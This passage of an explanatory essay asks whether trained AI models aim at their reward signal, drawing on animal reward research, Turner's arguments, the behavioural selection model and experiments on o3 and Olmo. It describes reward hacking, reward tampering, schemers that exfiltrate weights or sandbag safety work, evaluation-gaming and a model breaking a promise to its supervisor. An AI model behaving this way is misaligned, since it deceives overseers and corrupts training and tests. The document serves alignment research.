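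Animals can correct some of these estimates after a meal. In a 2008 study by Ivan de Araujo and colleagues, mice that couldn't taste sweetness still learned to prefer a spout that had delivered sugar, but not one that had delivered the sweetener sucralose, so something about the calories was rewarding even without the sweet taste. Jeff Beeler and colleagues reported in 2012 that normal mice gradually worked less for sucralose, much as they would if a reward had stopped coming. In terms of the table, the drink's estimated energy and its reward both fall from 2 towards 0. The correction can be slow or incomplete, since many animals keep drinking saccharin when it takes little effort.

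Competing drives also help keep reward aligned with fitness. In another of the commentaries, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues describe separate brain circuits for needs such as feeding, drinking and mating, and argue that together these track fitness better than any one of them pursued to excess. A mouse that is eating will eventually get thirsty and leave its food to drink. But Routtenberg and Lindy's rats kept pressing the lever despite their hunger, so this protection works only if no single signal is strong enough to override the others.

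Selection can change the reward system itself. Elaine Guevara and colleagues found in 2016 that gorillas have mutations in a sweet-taste gene that probably stop them from tasting the West African shrub's protein. They suggest the mutations may be a defence against its misleading sweetness. Ainslie gives the example of a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some human populations, though it may have become common for other reasons.

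Such changes are slow. If carriers of a variant have 5 per cent more offspring than non-carriers and always pass the variant on, its share takes about 94 generations to rise from 1 to 50 per cent, which is more than 2,000 years for humans. The contraceptive pill has been on sale since 1960, which is fewer than three human generations.

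## Whether a learner aims at its reward

A jewel beetle that mounts a beer bottle isn't trying to maximise its fitness. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argue that people who think it is confuse the process of evolution with the minds it produced. Selection favours designs that spread their genes. Some of those designs include goals, meaning states that a brain represents and acts to bring about, but spreading genes need not be one of those goals.

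Tooby and Cosmides give the example of Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups and later showed little sexual interest in one another. They attribute this to an evolved mechanism that dampens attraction between people who were close in early childhood. Among hunter-gatherers such people were often siblings, so the mechanism reduced inbreeding, but on a kibbutz it ruled out suitable partners. Someone working out what was best for their fitness would have made an exception for unrelated playmates.

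Other biologists thought behaviour involved more calculation. Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that the variety of social behaviour within a species might come from one underlying rule, such as maximising the number of offspring one rears. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives a reason to doubt this. People who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients don't start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant, as they would if taste adjusted to maximise fitness. The same page quotes Tooby and Cosmides's best-known statement of their view: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers."

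A learner's optimisation target is what its own choices are directed at, which can differ from what its training selected for. Reward is a more plausible target than fitness. A mouse's brain gets no signal of the mouse's fitness, but it gets reward signals many times a day, and the mouse might come to want them.

### Turner's argument

Textbooks often define reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that trained learners will not generally aim at that signal. His test is a choice between eating pizza without receiving reward and receiving reward without eating pizza. A learner that reliably chooses reward in such cases is a reward-seeker, even if it never explicitly thinks about reward.

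The argument is that reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. When a person goes out for pizza with friends, the first bite triggers a reward signal, and learning strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and decisions such as "if the slice is near my mouth, take a bite". These are about pizza, so the person becomes more inclined to seek pizza. If they had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, learning would have strengthened that thought too. A learner can therefore become a reward-seeker, but the most direct route requires it to already make some decisions for the sake of reward.

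Turner sees no reason to assume that a learner will aim at its reward. Suppose a robot learns to put rubbish in a bin, training only in a blue room. Nobody expects it to end up wanting blue walls, although they were there every time it received a reward. The comparison is imperfect, because a robot trained in many rooms would see blue walls only sometimes but would still receive a reward for success in every room.

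Turner expects that by the time the robot understands that a button controls its reward, it will already care about other things, such as clean floors. Pressing the button would train it to press again and neglect the floors, so a robot that cares about clean floors has a reason not to press it. He thinks people avoid becoming addicts for much the same reason.

In November 2022 Turner corrected the first step. Policy-gradient training doesn't always strengthen the computations that came before a reward. It makes particular actions more likely in particular situations, as the basic update shows:

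Δθ = α × A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the network's weights, α is the learning rate and A is the advantage. The last factor is the direction that most quickly makes action a more likely in situation s. Reward affects the update only through A, which scales or reverses the change. The network's input, s, need not include the reward. The formula doesn't create a desire for reward or rule one out. If the network already contains reasoning about reward that favours action a, the update can strengthen that reasoning.

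Turner rejects the common argument that training, by selecting learners that get a lot of reward, should produce learners that want reward. By the same reasoning, Turner says, evolution would have produced animals that want inclusive fitness. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal that is also the only red object around, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things.

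Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner points out that a learner with such a guarantee would have to become addicted to any drug that was rewarding enough, even if the nearest supply were on the other side of the world. The guarantee requires the learner to keep trying every action, and a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself.

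So it isn't true by definition that a learner aims at its reward. Turner's prediction that reward will be at most a minor aim is less certain, because it depends on what learners are computing when the reward arrives.

### Models that never receive their reward

Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, restates the argument in terms of selection. During training, a model acts in a series of episodes, a separate program scores its actions, and gradient descent adjusts the model's weights. If the model were conscious, it would wake up without memories, take some actions, fall unconscious and wake up again slightly changed. Ringer compares this with asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the others. Eventually the dogs sit on command, although none has ever received a biscuit.

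Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right. Reward had selected for reaching the coin, but during training, running right had earned as much reward as seeking the coin.

Ringer also concludes that a model's learned goal can't be to get more reward, since the model never sees any. That doesn't follow, because people can want things they will never experience, such as being remembered after they die, and a model could likewise represent a score it never receives. Ringer does accept that training could favour a model with an internal goal closely correlated with reward. A commenter on the essay objects that even this isn't guaranteed. Such a model might score very well, but gradient descent moves in small steps and may not find it if similar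 models score badly.

### Learners that plan

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without using a model of the world to plan. A planner that predicts the results of different actions and ranks them by expected reward aims at predicted reward by design. The purest case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that needs unlimited computing power. Turner agrees that AIXI maximises reward but doubts that real training produces anything like it.

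Practical planners are harder to classify. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, searches through moves. If the search reaches the end of a game, it uses the actual result. Otherwise it uses a learned estimate of who will win. The writer Gwern argues that AlphaZero aims at the reward for winning, since a long enough search would correct any error in the estimates. Turner replies that most of its strength comes from the estimates, so the system as a whole doesn't aim at reward directly. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* notes more generally that when a system has separate parts for choosing actions and estimating value, its complex plans usually depend on the learned estimates rather than the reward function.

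Suppose the cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 for binning rubbish and would get 10 for pressing its reward button. A planner that understands the button predicts 10 and presses it. A planner that relies on learned values and has never pressed the button may give it a value of 0, so it keeps cleaning. But if it presses the button once by accident, a learning rate of 0.5 raises that value to 5, and from then on it prefers the button. Turner accepts that this could happen and advises keeping an AI away from the button until it can understand what pressing the button would do to it.

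Turner imagined an agent that has only been rewarded for eating raspberries, with a reward of 1 each, and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. The agent foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries, so it stays away in order to keep getting raspberries. One critic answered that an agent able to predict this change could also predict the reward of 100, and that EfficientZero, a planning algorithm for games, would go straight for the blueberry. An agent that ranks its plans by predicted reward will take the blueberry, but one that ranks them by learned values favouring raspberries may not.

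### A model-free learner that follows reward

Gwern also argues that the conclusion fails even when limited to model-free training, because such training can produce a learner that does aim at reward. His example is a choice between two levers. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever because that one gives a reward. If experimenters then stop the training and move the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left. A second network has memory, and during training it sees a record of its own pulls and rewards while the reward moves back and forth between the levers. After training, its weights no longer change, but when the reward moves, it pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches.

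This is what a good statistician would do. Suppose the better lever gives a reward three times in four and the worse one once in four, and there is a 1 per cent chance that they have just swapped. An unrewarded pull of the lever that had been better is three times as likely if they have swapped, so each one triples the odds of a swap, which start at 1 to 99. After four unrewarded pulls in a row, the odds are 81 to 99. A fifth makes them 243 to 99, so a swap is now more likely than not and the statistician would try the other lever.

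The second network seems to pursue reward, although the algorithm that trained it doesn't plan. Gwern compares this with evolution, which can't plan but produced people who can. However, the network follows the record of rewards among its inputs, which during training always matched the reward used to adjust its weights. If someone later fed it a false record, it would probably follow that instead, just as the CoinRun agent kept running right. The example shows that a model-free algorithm can produce a reward-seeker, but the learner may still be seeking only a close correlate of its reward.

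### Learners that already know about reward

Reward-seeking could also spread because it earns more reward. Suppose an automatic checker has the wrong answer for one task in 20. A policy of doing each task properly earns 0.95 on average, while a policy of working out what the checker will reward earns 1. If learning follows the replicator equation with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the odds of the second policy by e^0.005. That policy needs about 2,760 steps to reach a probability of one half if it starts at one in a million, and about 920 if it starts at one in a hundred.

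In either case, the second policy's small advantage eventually wins out, provided the learner tries that policy often enough to discover that it earns more reward. It therefore matters how much the learner already reasons about reward when reinforcement learning begins. Turner had pictured a robot that starts with no such reasoning, much as people come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But before their first reward, language models have already read about reinforcement learning and about AIs that want reward.

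The 2022 essay mentioned pretrained language models but did not analyse them. In December 2025 Turner withdrew the argument that thoughts of reward come too late to become a main aim, and said he considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022. He suggested that a model might learn from its training text that clever AIs seek reward, and then behave that way. He also thought it would be easy to deliberately make a model prioritise reward, perhaps just by instructing it to.

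Varied training may also push a learner toward aiming at its reward. Turner noted in 2022 that solving mazes and writing sonnets could both strengthen reasoning about reward, while each task strengthens its own skills only some of the time. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar point about any single goal that applies in every context.

### Gaming a task and seeking the signal

Turner still held that reward is not by definition a learner's aim and that realistic reward functions don't represent goals. He also still predicted that ordinary training would not produce a learner whose main aim is the reward signal. Many readers thought reward hacking had already proved him wrong. He replied that the term covers two kinds of behaviour. One is gaming the task, as when a model writes the expected test results into its program instead of solving the problem. The other is seeking the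 signal, as when a model rewrites its reward function to return the highest possible number. He classed nearly all the reward hacking seen so far as gaming the task.

Turner's pizza test doesn't separate the two as it stands. A model that hard-codes test results gets reward without completing the task its developers had in mind, so it looks like a reward-seeker. But it may have taken passing the tests to be the task. A better test would offer three options:

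| Option | Program works | Tests pass | Reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | No | Yes |

A model that aims to write a working program chooses A, one that aims to pass the tests chooses B, and one that aims to get the reward signal chooses C. In ordinary training, hard-coded answers both pass the tests and earn the reward, so the behaviour alone can't show which of the two the model aimed at.

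A model's stated reasons also don't establish whether it aims at reward. If it writes "To get higher reward, I should do X", it could be speaking loosely about doing well, or using a phrase learned from its training text. It might also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

In 2025 Turner wrote that it would count against his prediction if ordinary training produced a system that chose reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. The second condition makes the prediction much harder to refute. A model that chose every answer purely because it expected a reward would not count against it unless the model also tried to influence the signal. Turner acknowledges that nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a model chooses its answers because it expects a reward.

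In a footnote to the 2022 essay, Turner guessed that most people, unless very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. By his test, this makes them reward-seekers about pizza only if pleasure is the brain's reward signal, and he doubted that it is.

### What reward could be in a mind

According to de Font-Reaulx, the reward in a standard learning algorithm is both the signal that updates the learner's values and what an ideal learner tries to obtain. Theories of reward in the brain differ on whether one thing can play both roles.

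Nativism is the view that reward consists of the inborn signals of primary reward. This view fits the temporal-difference account of the mouse, and many neuroscientists assume it. On a strict reading, it implies that those signals are the mind's only ultimate aim.

In the goal-based view, reward is progress towards whatever a person wants for its own sake. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, start from the fact that nature doesn't award animals points as a video game does. The taste of an apple is just another sensation, and the brain has to work out what it is worth. They extend Keramati and Gutkin's drive-reduction model from bodily needs to learned goals such as financial security or moral worth, so that an action is rewarding to the extent that it brings a person closer to those goals.

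In one experiment, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and their earnings depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. Someone with two lions and six elephants earned two units, so another elephant would have added nothing to their earnings. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how much each choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. This suggests the brain can compute value relative to a goal an experimenter has just introduced. The experiment is weaker evidence about what people ultimately want, because the animals were worth money.

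The third account is de Font-Reaulx's own, which he calls evidentialism. On this account, the mind aims at a quantity called basic value, which it can't observe directly, and inborn reward signals are evidence of how much basic value something has. Similarly, signals from the eye are evidence of how far away an object is, but the brain represents the distance rather than the signal.

### Stimulating one's own signal

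Having an electrode implanted to hold your reward signal at its maximum for the rest of your life would be an example of what AI researchers call wireheading. Rats that starved while pressing a lever for brain stimulation did something close to this, but people usually say they would refuse a machine that gave them perfect experiences in place of a real life.

If the inborn signal is what people ultimately want, they should accept the electrode. A nativist can reply that they refuse because they have never tried it, so it has no learned value for them, while their families and work have a great deal. That is a good explanation, but it is close to Turner's argument, since the signal trains the learned values and those values determine the choice. *In search of a principled theory of the 'value' of knowledge* similarly describes pleasure as a signal that an outcome deserves to become a goal.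 On that view, only a true hedonist acts for the sake of pleasure.

In Juechems and Summerfield's model, the brain measures the distance between a person's goal and its own record of her current state. If a student wants to become a lawyer, an electrode that made her brain register her law degree as finished would therefore produce the full reward. Under the goal-based view, she has no reason to accept an electrode that leaves her no closer to the degree. But she can object to this one in advance only if her goal is to be a lawyer, and not merely for her brain to register that she is one.

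De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational learner would treat the electrode's signal as misleading evidence. Suppose you think an unfamiliar food is equally likely to be good or worthless. A good food would trigger the signal 90 per cent of the time and a worthless one 20 per cent. If you taste it and the signal comes, the chance that the food is good rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent. If you know that an electrode caused the signal, the chance stays at 50 per cent, because the electrode would have caused it whether the food was good or worthless.

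This protects only a learner that knows where the signal came from. De Font-Reaulx notes that temporal-difference learning can find the right values without reasoning about the signal's source, as long as the signal is correct on average at each step. If the mind's target is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, the learned values will be wrong. A rat with an electrode in its brain has the same problem, because it cannot discount the signal.

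Addiction is harder for evidentialism to explain, because many people know what a drug does and still crave it. Evidentialism can account for this if craving is like an optical illusion in which two equal lines still look unequal after you have measured them. In that case, knowing the source of the signal corrects a person's judgement but not necessarily the values that drive their behaviour, so a learner that understands wireheading might still do it.

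### Where new goals come from

Nativists hold that goals that aren't inborn, such as wanting to be a lawyer, get their value from older rewards, as the tone in the mouse's cage did. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) examines this process alongside learning from other people. But value learned this way fades when the reward stops, as it did for the mouse on the trial without sugar. Parents can go on loving a child who gives them little but trouble, so nativists have to find some inborn reward that sustains their love.

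The goal-based view has the opposite problem. If people choose goals for the reward they will bring, and reward is progress towards a goal, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge this and say they don't know how people set goals. They suggest that people may develop some complex goals as ways to meet simple needs, and that others come from friends and advertising.

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, treat choosing a goal as a decision like any other. A person might decide to become a doctor because they have done well in science, because they expect a good salary or because they see others doing it. Molinaro and Collins admit that their theory is also somewhat circular, but think the circularity may be real and could help explain habits and addiction. It still has to start somewhere, and their account ties the value of some goals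 to inborn needs, which brings it close to nativism.

In evidentialism, the ultimate aim never changes. Someone who comes to want a career in law has raised their estimate of how much basic value it has. Both reasoning and experience can change such estimates. For example, a person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, before taking a bite. De Font-Reaulx, writing online as paul dfr, adds that an agent unsure whether its reward signals are accurate has a reason to avoid irreversible actions, in case it later learns that it was wrong about what is valuable.

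This avoids the circle, but only by assuming that a target exists from the start. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that determines how strongly a person is motivated. He imagines a man, Kurt, who aims at holiness. Kurt's psychology makes sense even if nothing is holy. But if aiming at, say, his priest's approval would produce the same signals and behaviour, something else must make holiness his target. Without an account of what that is, it is unclear what it would mean for one of Kurt's reward signals to be wrong.

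## What reward selects for in trained AI models

Turner's argument leaves open what a trained model will aim at, because many aims can produce the same well-rewarded behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) try to narrow down these aims in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* by asking which ones training would select. They treat a model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", meaning computations that affect its actions. A cleaning robot might have a pattern that makes it reach for any rubbish in front of it, for example.

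A pattern's influence is how much the model's actions depend on it. Researchers might estimate this by disabling the pattern, for example by setting some of the network's weights to zero, and measuring how much the probabilities of the model's actions change. In the behavioural selection model, a pattern is fit if the behaviour it causes gives it more influence in the deployed model. Reward is then a fitness function in the engineer's sense. Influence after training takes the place of descendants, though a pattern can gain influence without copying itself.

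It can be hard to say what counts as one pattern. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) started from the idea that circuits inside a network are units of selection, but came to see defining a circuit as the real problem, because different definitions lead to very different predictions. Mallen and Shlegeris avoid some of this difficulty by working mostly with motives, which they use only to predict behaviour. They say a model seeks X if it tends to choose actions it expects to lead to X, whether or not the network has a separate part for wanting X.

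### Different motives with the same reward

The main example is a coding agent whose reward for each task is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates the work. Suppose a task has ten tests, one of which is wrong and fails any correct program, and the reward model gives up to 1 point. An agent that writes a correct program and describes it honestly passes nine tests and gets, say, 0.7 from the reward model, for a total of 9.7. An agent that also satisfies the faulty test, and words its summary purely to score well, passes all ten tests and gets the full point, for a total of 11.

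A reward-seeker would get all 11 points. Nothing else affects selection in this example, so no motive could be fitter.

A schemer would also get 11. Mallen and Shlegeris use this term for a model that wants something its own selection would help bring about. For example, a model that wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future needs power after deployment, so it has to get through training with its motives intact, which it does by earning reward. Almost any long-term goal would lead to the same behaviour in training. However, a schemer loses fitness if it finds a better route to its goal, such as copying its weights out of the company or deliberately doing poor work on safety research.

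The same 11 points could also come from a mixture of narrow motives, such as wanting tests to pass and wanting the reward model's approval. Each motive affects behaviour only where it applies, and some could be fixed habits or rules without a goal. A mixture does badly on a new kind of task that none of its motives covers. If the model knows what would earn reward there, training strengthens whichever broader motive makes it act on that knowledge. But developers may use only a handful of reward functions, and then one motive for each would be enough.

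Some motives are fit only while a model's abilities are limited. Suppose a model wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. While it can get one only by passing tests, this motive earns as much reward as any other. Once the model learns to edit the file, it can raise the number without changing the reward that training uses, so acting on the motive in this way earns no reward. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, but here the failure of the proxy makes the motive that pursues it less fit.

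### What the model starts with

Selection doesn't favour one motive over another when both earn the same reward. Under the replicator equation, their relative shares would stay constant, so it matters how likely each one is before selection acts. Mallen and Shlegeris call these starting likelihoods an implicit prior, by analogy with Bayesian inference. They use the term to cover every influence on a motive's likelihood except selection on behaviour.

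Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is one source of this prior. Many current models probably never learn some kinds of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never try them during reinforcement learning. Developers can also make the motives they intend more likely from the start by describing them clearly in the text a model learns from.

A single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of narrow ones, which favours both reward-seekers and schemers over models with a mixture of narrow goals. Schemers are also favoured because there are vastly more possible long-term goals than ways to want reward. But a reward-seeker needs less reasoning to act than a schemer, since it doesn't have to work out why reward is useful, and a model acting out of habit needs even less. A schemer that spends all of training earning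 reward might turn into a reward-seeker as its unused reasons for seeking reward fade.

All of this is hard to quantify. The argument from the number of possible goals seems especially weak, since it's unclear how to count goals and training doesn't draw them at random. Training is unlikely to optimise behaviour completely, so an honest coding agent that scores 9.7 may survive if its motives were common enough at the start and agents that score 11 were rare.

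### Tests that developers run themselves

Companies also test their models and decide whether to deploy them or train them again, so reward isn't the only thing that affects selection. One possible test is an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that they will then try to remove this tendency. The test would separate motives that earn the same reward for coding:

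| What the model wants | Reward on the coding task | Response to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| What its developers intended | 9.7 | Refuses |
| Reward | 11 | Accepts |
| Influence in the deployed model | 11 | Refuses, so as to stay in use |
| A long-term goal that requires deployment | 11 | Refuses, for the same reason |
| Passing tests and pleasing the reward model | 11 | Depends on the offer |

A model that wants influence in deployment for its own sake is a fitness-seeker, because it aims to be selected, but it is not a reward-seeker. Redwood Research argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no extra reasoning about what reward is for. It argues that these advantages also make other kinds of fitness-seeking plausible.

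Ideally, testing would leave only the motives that developers intended. Unintended motives are harder to hide when the behaviour that earns the most reward in training may expose them in a test. But testing can also favour a competent schemer or influence-seeker, which has a strong incentive to look well-behaved. And if developers keep retraining a model until it passes, they may teach it to recognise tests. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

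Another approach, known as inoculation prompting, changes the instructions instead of the rewards. If developers expect some tests to be faulty, they can tell the model during training to make every test pass. A model that follows instructions then earns full reward, so cheating no longer has an advantage over obedience.

### How a trait spreads during training

The behavioural selection model ranks motives by fitness but doesn't predict how quickly one will replace another. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. They verified it on several models and reinforcement learning set-ups. They hope that measuring these pressures can settle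 arguments about why a misaligned trait spreads, so that developers can deal with its cause.

The Price equation gives the result for the simplest case, a learner that can adjust the probability of each answer separately. Let bᵢ be 1 if answer i shows a trait, such as flattering the user, and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's rate, B, is the total probability of the answers that show it. Under natural policy gradient, each answer's probability changes at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), so:

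dB/dt = Σᵢ pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)bᵢ = Cov(r, b) = B(1 − B)(r₁ − r₀)

Here r₁ is the average reward of answers with the trait, and r₀ is the average reward of those without it. The covariance is the selection part of the Price equation. There is no transmission part, because training can't change whether a given answer has the trait.

If 10 per cent of answers flatter the user and average a reward of 0.8, while the rest average 0.6, the rate of flattery rises at 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018. If one answer in a thousand does, the same reward advantage raises the rate about 90 times more slowly. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by Geodesic Research, describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which training amplifies what a model already tends to do.

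The covariance in the Price equation gives only the immediate change. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* explains that predicting later changes requires knowing how the covariance will change, which the equation doesn't provide. Shared weights make real models even harder to predict, because training on mathematics can make a model flatter users more even if flattery never increased its reward on a mathematics problem.

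### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. Earlier in 2026, *Physics of RL* reached the same conclusion from a toy model. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training was varied enough. On a log-log plot of starting probability against variety, a roughly straight line separated the cases where reward-seeking came to dominate from those where it didn't.

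Suppose a model can earn extra reward either through a habit that suits one environment or by reasoning about what its grader rewards. Compared with ordinary behaviour, the habit starts at odds of 1 to 100 and the reasoning at 1 to 10,000. Each of 1,000 updates multiplies both odds by e^0.01, but an update to a habit helps in only one environment, while an update to the reasoning carries over to all of them.

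| Number of environments | Updates in each | Share of habit | Share of reward reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 98.6% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 500 | 31.7% | 47.0% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.8% | 68.2% |

Both strategies earn the same reward in every row. With ten environments, the reasoning wins because it gets ten times as much practice as any one habit. If it starts ten times rarer, it needs four environments instead of two to overtake the habit.

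The calculation assumes that improvement in one environment transfers fully to the others. A comment on *Physics of RL* notes that the argument depends on this assumption, and adds that some motives may be able to improve faster than others. A model that thinks explicitly about reward may find better strategies sooner through exploration, even if such thinking doesn't help at first.

If the prediction is right, it limits what a standard remedy, varying the training tasks, can do. Variety does remove narrow proxies. Moving the coin around during training, for example, would have stopped the CoinRun agent from learning simply to run right. But a model that correctly works out what each grader rewards will still earn full reward however much the tasks vary.

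### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a series of increasingly serious opportunities to game their tasks, then gave them access to the code that calculated their reward. The models rewrote the code in a small fraction of one per cent of trials. This was an early sign that models could tamper with their reward directly, though the models tested are now long out of date. The rate of tampering is a poor measure of reward-seeking, because a model can choose every answer for the sake of reward without touching the code.

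Cheating does not show that a model seeks reward. A boat in a racing game that learns to spin in circles collecting points is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that sees it could hard-code the results of its tests, reasons that a grader would probably catch this, and solves the problem properly.

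Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, look for a causal connection between what a model believes about its grader and what it does. If a model chooses its actions to suit its grader, changing those beliefs should change its actions. They didn't simply state the grader's preferences in a prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test. In one of their examples, a model treats the stated preference as a trap and sides with the developers.

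The researchers instil each belief by fine-tuning the model they are studying on thousands of invented documents that describe a world where the belief is true. A language model writes these documents, which include company memos, news articles and academic papers. They cover only what the grader and others prefer, never how AI models behave, because the model being studied might just copy any behaviour it read about.

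Early trials gave each model a belief about only one party, and this didn't work. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that aimed to please users might follow a grader's preference because it assumed users shared it.

To rule this out, Højmark and colleagues set two parties against each other and fine-tuned two copies of the model. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words). The measure is the difference in log-odds between the copies:

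gap = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

R₁ is how often the first copy uses double quotation marks, and R₂ is how often the second does. A positive gap means the model favours the grader. The researchers checked the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version consistently favoured the party it was trained to please.

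### Reward-seeking in o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three harmless choices of coding style in 14 coding evaluations. On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, although the trend varied between evaluations. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and European law, how strongly the checkpoints favored one over the other changed little, so later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to anything they read.

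In another test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. Each rate comes from about 300 trials, and the log-odds follow from the formula above.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
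|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the higher rate. The larger change was therefore in the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty, which broke its promise less often. That copy also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, so keeping its promise meant going against the leadership's wishes. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises less common, perhaps because reading so much about honesty had brought it to mind.

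Deliberately training a model to cheat had a similar effect. After gpt-oss-120b learned to hack its rewards, its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 33 before.

These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can lead models to act on what they expect to earn reward. They don't yet meet the standard Turner set in 2025, which also required that models try to influence the reward signal itself. The tested checkpoints also lacked the safety training a company would normally add before release. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and acknowledge that the documents might favour one party in ways they didn't notice.

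The method can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer, because a model that pursues reward for its own sake and one that pursues it to protect some other goal would both try to satisfy the grader. A change in behaviour shows that the model's beliefs about the grader affect what it does, but not why.

Evidence from inside other models supports this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This would be expected if the model had been using the representation to earn reward.

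### An attempt to repeat the result with Olmo 3

The effect didn't appear in Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a study done during a course on AI safety research late that year, used the same kind of contrasting documents on checkpoints from before and after Olmo's reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers.

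Differences between the two studies could explain this. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than a typical frontier model, and its reinforcement learning was on a much smaller scale. Before that stage, Olmo also learns from example answers and from comparisons between better and worse ones, whereas OpenAI's run focused on capabilities. If reward-seeking starts out rare and needs long, varied training to spread, it should appear in o3 before Olmo.

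A negative result could also come from the method. Højmark and colleagues found in early experiments that models could answer questions about their new beliefs but often failed to use them when writing code. They had to change the training recipe to make the beliefs more prominent, and some tasks still rarely elicited them. A smaller model might have more trouble applying what it learned. To check, researchers could train a version of Olmo to please its grader and see whether the documents affect it.

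Meinke, who co-wrote the o3 paper, wrote two days after the Olmo result that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. The evidence is good for some frontier models on tasks that resemble their training. The Olmo experiment gives reason to doubt that every model becomes reward-seeking as soon as a program starts grading its answers. Following one open model through a much longer and more varied training run would be more informative, because its developers could vary the amount of training and the range of tasks separately.

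### Selection after training, and reflection

The behavioural selection model treats training as finished when deployment begins, but some systems keep learning after that. One reply in a discussion of the model suggests replacing influence "through deployment" with influence at a particular time. Everything that affects a pattern's influence up to that time then counts towards its fitness, including what users and other AIs do.

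A model's behaviour can change even while its weights stay fixed, if its copies share a memory that they can all read and write. Ideas in that memory affect behaviour, and some will spread better than others, regardless of what training rewarded. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that fitness-seekers could begin with selfish and unambitious aims, then develop coordinated long-term ones through channels like this shared memory. A test before deployment wouldn't detect aims that arise later.

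Mallen and Shlegeris also acknowledge that their model does not handle reflection well. An AI that reasons for a long time, building on its earlier conclusions as human cultures do, might arrive at preferences that have little to do with the behaviours that earned reward. They regard current discussion of this as speculative. When the forum LessWrong featured their essay, the accompanying comment praised it but called reflection a major omission and predicted that reflection would be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs.

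## Whether human evolution is evidence about AI training

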